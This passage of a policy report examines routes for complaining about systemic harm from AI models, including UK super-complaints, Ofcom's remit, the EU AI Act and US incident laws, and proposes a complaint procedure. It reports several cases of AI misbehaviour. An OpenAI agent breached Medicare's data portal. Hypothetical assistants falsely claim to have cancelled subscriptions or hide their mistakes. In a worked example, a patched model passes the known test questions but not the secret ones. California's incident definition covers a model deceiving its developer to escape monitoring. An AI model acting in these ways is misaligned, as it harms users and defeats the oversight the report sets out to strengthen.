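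The review contains no figure for what super-complaints cost, but it discusses whether the IOPC's work on general lessons, which includes super-complaints, was taking resources away from individual cases. The IOPC was carrying out 61 per cent fewer independent investigations than it used to. It denied that its work on general lessons was responsible, and blamed more complex cases and difficulty recruiting investigators. Fairfield could not rule out some trade-off. Super-complaints alone are unlikely to explain much of the fall, since the three bodies had completed only five in five years.

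Fairfield was more critical of what happened to the IOPC's recommendations in general. Police forces and other organisations had accepted 83 per cent of those the IOPC made after specific investigations and reviews, but it was often unclear whether they had acted on them. The IOPC had no legal power to make them explain. There was also no central record of recommendations from the IOPC, HMICFRS and the College. Super-complaints have the same weakness, because the joint investigation ends when the three bodies publish their report, and each is then responsible for any further work of its own.

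In *Police Conduct and Complaints*, published in March 2022, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee was already concerned that nobody monitored whether forces acted on the IOPC's recommendations. It asked the government to review regularly how well local policing bodies held chief constables to account for this. Fairfield still found a gap almost two years later, and recommended that the Home Office consider giving the IOPC or another organisation the legal powers and money to check.

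Such powers would probably have been useful after the stalking report. Chief constables accepted its recommendations, and the main difficulty was finding out which forces had carried them out and what was holding back the others. The powers would have made less difference to the immigration complaint, where everyone knew that the police were still sharing data. The Home Office considered the recommendations, as Parliament had required, and refused a firewall.

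## Where complaints about AI models can go today

Britain has no super-complaint procedure designed for AI models. An organisation with evidence about a model has to find a regulator whose existing powers cover that model. Whether they do depends on how the product works, who sells it and what harm it does. The European Union, Australia and the United States have their own complaint routes, but only Australia's closely resembles Britain's super-complaint system.

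### Which AI products the Online Safety Act covers

Eight in ten UK children and two thirds of adults now use AI chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom is a limited route for complaints about them because the *Online Safety Act 2023* does not regulate chatbots as a category. The Act covers services that let users share content with one another, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it does none of these things and cannot generate pornography.

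Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces. The table is based on the limits that Ofcom (2026) set out in February.

| Product | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chatbot on a social network, where users share its output | Covered, in the same way as content that people create |
| Chatbot that searches several websites to answer | Covered for what users find in or through its search results |
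| Image generator that lets users share images with one another | Covered for the shared images |
| Image generator that works alone but can produce pornography | Must use age checks to keep children away from the pornography |
| Chatbot that answers only from its own model, with no sharing and no pornography | Not covered |

Ofcom's rules can therefore cover some answers in a conversation and not others. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to stop taking a medicine. If the assistant searches the web, the rules may apply to its answer, but if it relies on what the model learned in training, they probably don't. The user may not notice whether it searched. An evaluator preparing a complaint for Ofcom should record which failures involved a search.

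The limits mattered in January 2026, when people used Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to create sexualised images of real people, including children, and share them on the social network X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It could investigate X because users share content there, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, where it could only consider whether xAI had broken the age-check rules for pornography.

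The X investigation was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had discovered that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without making a finding so that it could focus on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional decision on the rest.

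Ofcom is also investigating Novi, whose AI companion chatbot had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. The case is again about age checks for pornography. Those rules would be little help to a charity worried that lonely adults become dependent on companion chatbots.

### What the government has changed and proposed

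On 16 February the government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Parliament then gave ministers the power to do so in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, but they had not used it by 8 December, when they opened a seven-week consultation. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is consulting only on how to close the gap, and that it proposes a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee.

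The consultation announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) closes on 26 January 2027, with regulations to follow later that year. As well as chatbots, it covers generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess how likely their services are to produce illegal content and reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine non-compliant providers up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

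The department pointed out that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to see. Super-complaints are meant for this kind of hidden harm. But the new power covers only illegal content and the use of AI services in serious offences. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* also notes this limit. A chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous advice about dieting, or steers people in debt to expensive firms, may not be producing anything illegal.

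An organisation might still be able to make a super-complaint about such behaviour. A super-complaint must concern a feature of a regulated service that is causing significant harm, but the rules do not require the feature to break one of the Act's safety duties. A chatbot that searches the web is a regulated service, so Ofcom could arguably accept a complaint about advice that those duties do not cover. Ofcom would then have to explain publicly that it could do little about the advice. This might help a charity that wanted Parliament to change the law, but not one that wanted the chatbot fixed soon.

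### Why nobody had used the online safety procedure

Ofcom had received no online safety super-complaints by 16 July 2026, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). There was no public sign of one by early December either, but Ofcom usually announces a complaint only after checking the organisation's eligibility, so one that arrived in November might not yet be public.

The procedure may be too new. It opened at the turn of the year, and Ofcom published its final guidance on 10 February (Ofcom, *Statement and Guidance*, 2025), so by July organisations had had the guidance for only five months. The CMA waited a year for its first super-complaint after taking over from the OFT, but the police procedure received its first within weeks. Much of the wider regime is also unfinished. In *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027, and some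 organisations may want to see how the new duties work before complaining about what those duties leave out.

The rules may also be putting organisations off. The Online Safety Act Network's *Response to DSIT consultation on the OSA super-complaint mechanism*, written with the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, warned that the eligibility criteria would significantly limit the number of expert organisations able to complain. Which? was concerned that Ofcom could reject a complaint because a court or another regulator was already considering some minor part of it. That could easily happen with AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI in February, so Ofcom might have rejected a super-complaint about Grok for this reason.

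Some organisations may have found they did not need a super-complaint. Ofcom opened an investigation a week after contacting X, whereas the super-complaint procedure normally takes 120 days. Others may still be collecting evidence, or may be saving their complaint for something more important, since each can normally make only one every six months.

These explanations are all plausible, and more than one may be right. Knowing how many organisations have sent Ofcom the form saying they intend to complain would help show which ones apply. Many forms but no complaints would suggest that organisations were still preparing their cases or had given up partway, while very few forms would suggest that they never thought the procedure worthwhile.

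### Other British regulators

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which takes super-complaints about consumer markets, has no general power over AI models, but it can enforce consumer law against companies that use them. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide, without going to court, that a company has broken consumer law and fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If an assistant falsely told customers that it had cancelled their subscriptions, the CMA could act against the company responsible even if no one understood why the model did it.

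The FCA can take complaints about markets for financial services. An insurer that uses a chatbot to handle claims is still responsible for treating its customers properly, so a designated body could complain about a pattern of wrong refusals, much as Which? complained about insurers' claims handling in general. The FCA's position on general-purpose assistants is less clear. Advising someone on how to deal with a loan can require its permission, but it is uncertain when a general-purpose assistant is giving such advice.

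The ICO does not receive super-complaints. A person can complain to it about the use of their own personal data, and can authorise a nonprofit to complain for them. The ICO must tell the complainant the outcome, but does not have to publish it. Organisations cannot complain about a general pattern without authorisation from someone whose data is involved, because the government decided in 2021 not to let them.

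A similar restriction shaped a 2025 complaint in Norway. The privacy group noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. ChatGPT invented facts for many users, but noyb's case rested on what it had said about one man. Under data protection law, the ICO would have no grounds to investigate a chatbot that invented facts only about medicines, because information about medicines isn't personal data.

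### The European Union's AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act in each member state. An AI evaluator would only need grounds to believe that someone had broken the Act, and would not have to show that it was independent or that it represented anyone.

The authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures, but the Act sets no deadline and does not require a reply. EU data protection law is stricter, because it lets a complainant go to court if the data protection authority has not reported on progress or the outcome within three months.

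Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act that year kept this date but postponed most duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Many of these duties now start in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. People therefore gained the right to complain well before most of the rules they might want to invoke take effect.

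Chatbots must already make clear that they are machines unless this is obvious. The Act bans certain forms of manipulation, as well as AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A charity could try to use the ban on exploitation against an assistant that steered people in debt to expensive firms. It would have to show that the assistant exploited their situation, and poor advice alone would probably not be enough.

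The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, more responsibility for products, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own model. A complaint about such a product may therefore end up with the AI Office even if the complainant first sends it to a national authority.

### Complaints and alerts to the AI Office

Article 89 gives a separate right of complaint to downstream providers, which are companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model. A firm that runs a debt advice service on another company's model could complain that the developer had broken the Act. It would have to describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain why it thinks the developer broke them. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. It does not require the AI Office to reply to complaints.

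Downstream providers can have very good evidence because they see how a model behaves with real customers, which outside evaluators generally cannot. But they depend on the developer, much as an embedded evaluator does. A firm may hesitate to accuse the company that supplies its main product, especially if switching models would be expensive. An evaluator can use this route only if it also builds AI systems.

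Article 90 is closer to a super-complaint in what it covers. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also do so if it believes a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which would bring extra duties for the developer. The panel does not have to wait for an incident or show that anyone has broken the law.

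The AI Office may respond by demanding documents, testing the model or requiring the developer to reduce the risk, or it may do nothing. It must tell the AI Board, where member states sit, about any formal measures, but it does not have to answer the panel in public. The route has been available since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect.

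Evaluators could send their findings to members of the panel and hope the panel issues an alert. This would work well for evidence that a model deceives its users or helps with dangerous tasks, because the panel's members should be able to judge the tests. It would work less well for a modest financial loss spread over thousands of people, which may not look like a risk at EU level. The panel has no duty to explain why it ignored an evaluator, so the evaluator could be left without an answer, which super-complaints were designed to prevent.

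### Trusted flaggers

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give priority to reports of illegal content from accredited organisations, called "trusted flaggers", and decide on them without undue delay. National regulators can give this status to organisations that have expertise in detecting illegal content, are independent of online platforms, and work accurately and objectively.

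The criteria for trusted flaggers resemble Ofcom's, but flaggers send their notices to the company, and each notice concerns particular items that the flagger believes are illegal. An organisation could use a notice to get a fake intimate image removed from a social network, but not to make an AI developer explain why the model kept producing such images. But trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on their notices, and a series of these reports could provide evidence of a recurring problem.

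### Australia's designated complaints

Australia copied the British consumer model in 2024. Its law lets designated bodies complain to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) about significant or systemic problems in a market. The government designated the consumer group CHOICE, the Consumer Action Law Centre, and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia. Each can normally make one complaint a year.

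The ACCC, like the CMA, has 90 days to publish a response. If it decides to act, it must also begin within six months. This partly addresses a weakness in the British procedure, where the law sets no deadline for a regulator to start the work it promises. The six-month deadline does not guarantee a remedy, because the ACCC could meet it by opening an inquiry that takes years.

CHOICE made the first designated complaint in 2025, about electricity companies that gave different plans the same name. Customers might read on a bill that they could save money by switching to a cheaper plan, but could easily think they were already on it because it had the same name as their own. The ACCC agreed that the problem justified further action. The case shows the procedure can get a regulator to take up a confusing practice, although it is early to judge what customers gained.

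Unlike the British consumer test, the Australian procedure covers small businesses, so the small business council could complain about a coding assistant that hid its mistakes from the firms using it. The complaint would still have to concern a possible breach of competition or consumer law, or something else within the ACCC's powers, so some worrying model behaviour might not qualify.

### Incident reports in the United States

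California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The law defines an incident narrowly, so most of the faults an evaluator could measure in a consumer chatbot would not qualify. The definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

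Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office, so an evaluator would not need accreditation. But the office does not have to reply. From 2027 it will publish a yearly summary that combines the reports without identifying who was involved, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Someone who sent a report might therefore never learn whether anybody had investigated it.

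New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments news service. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The deadline is much shorter than California's, but in both states the report is about an incident and normally comes from the company responsible.

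### Petitions to federal agencies

Federal law gives any interested person the right to petition an agency to make, change or repeal a rule. This suits systemic harm because a rule applies to everyone. If the agency refuses, it must give brief reasons, and the petitioner can often challenge the refusal in court. However, the agency usually has no fixed deadline to respond. In 1999, environmental groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency refused in 2003. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the agency's reasons were inadequate.

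Organisations can also ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate a company. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, did this in March 2023, arguing that OpenAI's GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to public safety. By July the FTC was investigating OpenAI, according to press reports. The complaint may have helped prompt the investigation, but the FTC had no duty to say whether it did or to give its view of the group's arguments.

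The nearest American equivalent to a super-complaint is the defect petition for vehicles. Anyone can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate a possible safety defect. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial. A petition can concern software that drives a car, so this route already covers one kind of deployed AI.

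The agency does not always keep to the deadline. It did not answer a 2019 petition about sudden acceleration in Tesla cars until January 2021. It found no evidence of a defect and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. British regulators answered the consumer and financial super-complaints on time, perhaps partly because so few organisations can make them.

### What only the developer knows

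In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

None of Australia's three designated bodies could have complained about the breach that summer, because neither they nor evaluators could have discovered it from outside. Unless the portal's operator noticed the intrusion, the government depended on OpenAI to report it. Evaluators might have found in tests that the agent tended to go beyond its instructions, and a designated body could have complained about that tendency.

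American reporting laws would probably not have helped much. New York's law was not yet in force. California's would have required a report within 15 days only if the breach met the law's narrow definition, which seems unlikely because the direct effects were minor. Even then, the report would have gone to an office in California, which had no duty to pass it on to Australia. Under Australia's own data breach law, the organisation that holds the personal information has the duty to notify, but it cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

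Outsiders can also use a developer's report in a later complaint. One breach shows little about how often agents ignore limits, but a series of published incidents could show that the behaviour recurs, and evaluators could then test for it. This requires public reports that are detailed enough to compare, which California's yearly summary will not provide.

The table compares the routes. "Systemic behaviour" means a recurring fault that a complainant can show without pointing to one harmful incident.

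| Route | Who may use it | Does systemic behaviour qualify? | Is a public answer required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK online safety super-complaint | Eligible entities | Yes, if it is a feature of a regulated service or its provider's conduct | Yes |
| UK consumer or financial super-complaint | Designated bodies | Yes, if it is a feature of the market | Yes |
| UK data protection complaint | The person affected, or a nonprofit they authorise | Only through that person's data | No, but the complainant must learn the outcome |
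| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Yes, if it may break the Act | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 89 | Downstream providers | Yes, if it may break the Act | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel | Yes, if the risk is at EU level | No |
| EU trusted flagger notice | Accredited organisations | No, only particular illegal content | No, but the platform must decide on the notice |
| Australian designated complaint | Three designated bodies | Yes, if it is within the ACCC's remit | Yes |
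| California incident report | Developers and the public | No, only critical safety incidents | No |
| New York incident report, from 2027 | Large developers | No, only critical safety incidents | No |
| US petition for a federal rule | Any interested person | Yes | No, but a refusal must give the petitioner reasons |
| US complaint to the FTC | Anyone | Yes, if it may break consumer law | No |
| US vehicle defect petition | Anyone | Yes, for safety defects in vehicles | Yes, if the agency refuses |

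## How a super-complaint procedure for AI models could work

Tennison (2024), in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*, presents super-complaints as one model for dealing with the harm that AI systems do to groups of people. Tennison, who founded the campaign group Connected by Data, thinks lawmakers could start from online safety law and extend it to other areas where organisations use AI. The group had commissioned a legal analysis, which found gaps in UK law where automated decisions cause indirect harm spread over many people, according to Connected by Data's *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?*

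Others have proposed parts of the same idea. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposed that European regulators fast-track trusted flaggers' complaints about online platforms, and cited Britain's police super-complaints as a precedent. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised the first draft of the AI Act for giving consumer groups no right to complain. It pointed to EU timber rules, under which authorities must accept "substantiated concerns" from outside groups and should try to check the companies involved. In Britain, the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, has asked Parliament for a right to make collective complaints about data protection.

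The main rival proposal is an ombudsman. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) recommended exploring an "AI ombudsman" that would support people affected by AI and help regulators see harm as it occurs. This would suit people who know that an AI system has wronged them, but it would do less for someone who pays a firm £300 on an assistant's advice and never learns that a charity would have helped for free. An ombudsman could work well alongside super-complaints, because its cases would give super-complainants evidence of real losses.

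None of these proposals explains how a complaint about an AI model would be handled from filing to answer, so most of the design has to be inferred from how the existing British procedures have worked.

### Which regulator receives the complaint

In July 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had material that it believed showed TikTok's recommender system harming children in ways the EU's AI Act bans. It warned in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions* (2025) that it could not file a complaint until Ireland named an authority to receive one.

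A British complainant could have the opposite problem, with several regulators each responsible for part of the complaint. In evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, the ICO was confident of its powers over AI where a harm involves personal data, while Ofcom stressed that it regulates particular sectors. The committee was interested in a dedicated AI regulator, but the regulators preferred a co-ordinating body, Computer Weekly reported.

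The CMA, FCA, ICO and Ofcom already work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Consumer interest and AI* asks whether a clear route to a regulator or ombudsman would make consumers more confident. The forum could receive every AI super-complaint and choose a regulator within, say, ten working days. Parliament would need to require that regulator to answer the whole complaint, including any part it had to pass to someone else.

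The regulator would also need power to demand information. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects online safety super-complaints to lead to requests about companies' internal practices, risk assessments and incidents of harm. To investigate a complaint about an AI model, the regulator would also need conversation logs, version histories and a working copy of any model the developer withdraws. The police investigators learned a great deal from access to files, even though they could not order forces to change. Without access to records, an AI regulator would struggle to justify ordering changes.

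### Who accredits complainants

A list of approved complainants kept by a minister would be simple to run, but one charity waited three years and nine months for the right to complain to the FCA, which is far too long for AI. Letting the regulator check each complainant's eligibility, as Ofcom does, would suit new evaluators better. The government expected fewer than 100 organisations to meet Ofcom's criteria (Hansard, 2025), compared with the 16 on the police list.

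Ofcom's criteria would need two changes. Expertise in testing AI models should count even if the organisation has never worked on online safety, and an evaluator should be able to rely on a partner to represent the people affected. The evaluator could then lead a joint complaint when most of the evidence is technical.

This arrangement would let a regulator turn away an organisation that had criticised it. Several peers objected that the online safety rules include no right of appeal. Another member of the forum could review a refusal within 15 days. This would cost little, and the reviewer would have less reason to resent the complainant.

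### Model, product or practice

A complaint about a product usually stays relevant longer than one about a model version, but several companies may supply parts of the product. A bank's assistant might use one company's model and another's search engine, and an outsider may not be able to tell which caused the fault. The complainant should only have to name the product, and the regulator should be able to demand records from every company that supplies part of it.

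Consumer law already covers some systemic harms from AI models. The government's guidance *What are super-complaints?* defines a market feature to include a supplier's conduct "whether or not in the market concerned". If a company sells an AI assistant, the way it trains its model could therefore count as a feature of the market for assistants. The definition is harder to apply to a developer that only supplies the model to a bank.

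The EU's channel for downstream providers takes complaints about the model developer, but it accepts a narrower range of them. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*, complaints must concern particular legal duties, such as providing technical documentation, having a copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, assessing systemic risks. A complaint about poor debt advice would qualify only if the developer had also broken one of those duties.

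### The developer's reply and the confidential annex

The developer should have a fixed period, perhaps three weeks, to reply after the complaint arrives. Otherwise, the regulator might publish technical mistakes that the developer could have quickly pointed out. The developer should get no warning before the complaint arrives, because it could then patch the model's answers to the test questions. It should also get a few days to check the regulator's draft response for factual errors. If it missed either deadline, the regulator would proceed without its input.

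Some evidence would be dangerous to publish. An evaluator might find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a poison, and should be able to prove this to the regulator without making the prompt public. When the UK Government first consulted on online safety super-complaints, it proposed letting Ofcom leave information out of its response if publication might endanger someone, harm national security or reveal commercially sensitive material.

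For AI, the complainant could put dangerous details in a confidential annex. The regulator would give the developer the details needed to fix the fault. The public version would still name the product, describe the harm and state how often the tests produced it. Almost any developer would consider a high failure rate commercially sensitive, so the exception for commercial material should be narrow. A regulator could reasonably withhold details of how a safety filter works, but should still publish its failure rate.

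### Urgent harm and later reports

Tennison argues that there must be a way to act quickly on group harm, and possibly to stop an organisation using a system while a regulator investigates. In the Lords debate, Viscount Camrose asked whether the public should hear about a serious risk before Ofcom had finished its work.

An urgent route could give the regulator five working days to decide on a temporary measure when there is credible evidence of a risk to life. For example, if an assistant was encouraging people to stop taking essential medicines, the regulator could make the developer block such advice or show a warning. Switching off the whole assistant could itself cause harm if millions of people rely on it. An urgent complaint would not count towards the limit of one complaint every six months. To discourage complainants from calling everything urgent, the regulator could move a weak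 case to the ordinary route, where it would count towards the limit.

Complainants also need to learn what happened afterwards. *There is literally zero funding* (2026), a study of the EU's trusted flaggers, found that accreditation made platforms act faster and more often, but that flaggers received little feedback from platforms or regulators. After an AI super-complaint, the regulator should publish reports at six and 18 months. Each would cover what the regulator and the developer had promised, what they had done, and how the current version of the product performed when retested.

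### A debt complaint from start to finish

Suppose a debt charity and an AI evaluator complain together about an assistant that steers people in debt to paid firms. The evaluator has asked 500 questions four times each and found steering in about 4 per cent of the replies. The regulator has 90 days to respond and can order changes. On day 1 the charity and the evaluator file:

- a description of the feature ("the assistant's recommendations to people in debt") and of the people it harms
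- the questions, replies, scoring rule, test dates and product versions
- accounts from 12 clients who paid a firm, with screenshots where they kept them
- an estimate that users lose £60,000 a month, which marks as guesses that 50,000 people ask about debt each month and that a tenth of those steered pay £300
- a flaw report they sent the developer three months earlier, and its reply
- details of their funding and of any agreements with AI companies
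- the change they want, which is for the assistant to mention free debt advice whenever it recommends a paid firm

They choose half of the 500 questions at random and put them in the confidential annex. The developer has never seen these 250 questions.

On day 10 the regulator accepts the complaint, sends the developer everything except the annex, and orders it to keep a working copy of the current version. It also asks for three sets of records by day 31:

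- **Logs:** a random sample of 10,000 UK conversations about debt, with names and account numbers removed.
- **Usage data:** how many people ask about debt each month, which version answers them, and how often they follow a link to a paid firm.
- **Earlier internal tests:** any tests of the assistant's debt advice, what they found, and what the developer did about it.

The regulator also asks whether any recommended firms pay the developer. Conversations about debt can reveal illness or family trouble even when no name is attached, so regulator staff read the sample on a secure system that the developer controls and take away only the results.

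The records show that the complainants made two mistakes, which they could not have corrected from outside. The assistant steered users in 240 of the 10,000 real conversations, or 2.4 per cent, partly because real users mentioned bailiffs less often than the test questions did. But 200,000 people a month ask about debt, four times the charity's guess. If each has one such conversation and the charity is right about what happens next, the monthly loss is

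200,000 × 0.024 × 0.1 × £300 = £144,000

This is more than twice the original estimate, although the assistant fails less often than the evaluator thought. In its internal tests, the developer had checked whether the assistant's debt advice was accurate, but not whether it mentioned free help.

On day 40 the developer replaces the model and asks the regulator to drop the complaint. The evaluator puts all 500 questions to the new version, once each. The assistant doesn't steer the user in any of its replies to the 250 questions the developer has seen, but it does in 10 of its replies to the 250 secret questions in the annex. If the fault were equally common in both halves, the chance that all 10 failures would fall in the secret half would be about one in 1,100. The developer has almost certainly fixed the answers to the questions it knew about, intentionally or not, without fixing the underlying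 fault. The regulator repeats the test, gets a similar result and continues with the complaint.

By day 90 it has to publish an answer. The table shows three possibilities, for this regulator and for one that can only recommend.

| What the regulator finds | If it can order changes | If it can only recommend |
|---|---|---|
| The new version passes the secret questions, and the developer can explain the fault | Closes the complaint with reasons and orders a retest in six months | Closes the complaint with reasons and invites the evaluator to retest |
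| The fault remains | Publishes a provisional order to mention free advice and to test each new version for steering | Recommends the same changes and asks for a public action plan within 56 days |
| Much of the cause lies elsewhere, such as misleading websites run by the paid firms | Orders the changes within its powers and passes the rest to a named regulator | Sends its evidence and recommendations to the developer and the other regulator |

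Even if the new version steered nobody in reply to the 250 secret questions, the true rate of steering on similar questions could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, so the regulator would order a retest.

The evidence in this case supports the second answer. The developer gets 30 days to comment on the provisional order, and the final order follows on about day 135. If nothing changed, users would lose about £640,000 between the complaint and the final order. The regulator could prevent much of this loss by accepting a legally binding promise from the developer as soon as the records arrived.

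### The same complaint without the power to order changes

Now suppose the regulator can only ask and recommend. The developer supplies its monthly user count but withholds its logs, citing privacy, and its internal tests, citing confidentiality. On day 40 it deletes the old model. The regulator still has the clients' accounts and can repeat the evaluator's tests on the new version, but it cannot find out how often the assistant steers real users or whether the developer ever tested for the problem.

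On day 90 the regulator publishes the results from the secret questions, recommends that the assistant mention free advice, and lists the records that the developer refused to provide. The developer might well agree, since the change costs little and the report brings bad publicity. But if the developer earns money from referrals, it might refuse, and the regulator could then do little except tell ministers.

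The complainants would still have one advantage over organisations that complain about the police, which often have to rely on forces' own accounts of how they have changed. An evaluator can test an assistant the day after the developer announces a fix and publish the results. Recommendations alone should therefore achieve somewhat more with deployed AI models than they have in policing, at least for faults that show up in a conversation.

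If Parliament grants only one new power, it should probably be the power to demand records and preserve old models. With that power, the regulator could have established and published the scale of the loss, making it much harder for the developer to defend a refusal.

### Objections and replies

Regulators already receive a lot of information about AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four outside sources under the EU's AI Act alone, including whistleblowers. But patterns can go unnoticed even when there are many complaints. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined how a municipality handled complaints about one of its algorithms. Each complaint went to the caseworker responsible, and according to the documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. The municipality might therefore have missed systematic errors and never asked the developers to correct them.

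A regulator may know about a problem and not act on it. The ICO received nearly 40,000 data protection complaints in a year and issued two fines, according to Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026), although fines are a crude measure of action because a regulator can settle a complaint in other ways. The FCA already knew about home insurance pricing before Citizens Advice complained. A super-complaint about AI might similarly do more to force a public answer than to tell the regulator anything new.

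Complaints could also overwhelm the few staff who understand AI models. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) warns that regulators have to sift every concern, however spurious, and that the public will expect faster answers now that AI speeds up complaining. Peers had a similar worry about Ofcom, and the minister replied that it had £72.6 million for online safety in 2025–26. Even with enough money, a regulator would need time to hire or train people who can interpret model tests.

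The British record suggests that the regulator could manage the number of complaints. Consumer bodies made only about 15 between 2001 and 2018, far fewer than the 200 a year that would result if 100 organisations each complained every six months. A team of four working on the debt complaint for 90 days would use a little over one person's working year. Large AI developers could pay for this work through a compulsory fee, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) proposed as a way to fund the EU's AI Office.

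A few established bodies might come to control which problems reach the regulator. Which? alone has made nine super-complaints. In the Lords, Lord Stevenson feared that Ofcom would miss valid complaints because nobody could find a suitable organisation to make them in time. Checking eligibility case by case helps, but groups would still have to pay for 2,000 test conversations and someone able to score them. A small testing fund for groups that have never complained before would help more. Accredited bodies should also have to publish the requests for help they turn down, with reasons, so that others can see which problems nobody is taking up.

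Rival companies could misuse the procedure by paying an evaluator to look for faults only in a competitor's product. Complainants should therefore disclose all funding from AI companies and run the same tests on at least two competing products. A fault that a rival paid to find may still be real, and the regulator's own retest would show whether it was. Campaigners are harder to restrain, because they can announce a complaint to the press on the day they file it. The regulator can only respond by publicising a rejection as widely as it can.

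Developers may also cut off evaluators that complain. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the AI Act to include a "safe harbour" for people who audit AI systems in good faith. A British version could stop developers from closing an evaluator's accounts or suing over tests used in a complaint the regulator had accepted. It could not easily protect the employee-like access that some developers give evaluators voluntarily, because a developer could give another reason for not renewing the agreement, so evaluators without such access would probably have to make most of the complaints.

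Finally, a public answer could give false comfort if the regulator had no power to act on it. Lord Stevenson complained that online safety super-complaints have no direct outcome, because Ofcom may learn something and do nothing. The published response should therefore begin by stating what the regulator cannot do and name anyone who can. If a regulator could neither demand records nor influence the product, it would be better to give it those powers before inviting complaints.

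### How to judge a trial

A trial could last two years, the same time limit Lord Clement-Jones wanted for a review of the online safety rules. Ministers should decide how to measure the trial's success before the first complaint arrives, because almost any public response can look like a success afterwards. The thresholds in the table are only suggestions.

| Measure | How to count it | Result that would support continuing |
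|---|---|---|
| Complaints about problems the regulator did not know of | Staff keep a dated list of known AI problems, and an outsider compares each complaint with it | At least a third |
| Verified changes in model behaviour | An independent tester uses new questions six months after the response | At least half of the complaints the regulator upholds |
| Valid complaints that never arrived | A researcher interviews organisations that were ineligible or gave up | Few, and no serious harm missed |
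| Staff time | The regulator records the days spent on each complaint | Under 300 working days on average |
| Evaluators that lose access | Evaluators report closed accounts and ended agreements for a year after complaining | None without a convincing reason |

The third measure develops a suggestion from Lord Stevenson, who wanted to know whether valid complaints were failing to get through and what difference they would have made. Viscount Camrose wanted Parliament to see how many complaints Ofcom upheld and rejected. Those figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since a high rejection rate could mean the complaints were poor or the regulator too strict.

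A small trial would produce very uncertain results. If the regulator upheld ten complaints and six led to a verified change, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Developers also fix many faults without any complaint, so some of those six changes would have happened anyway.

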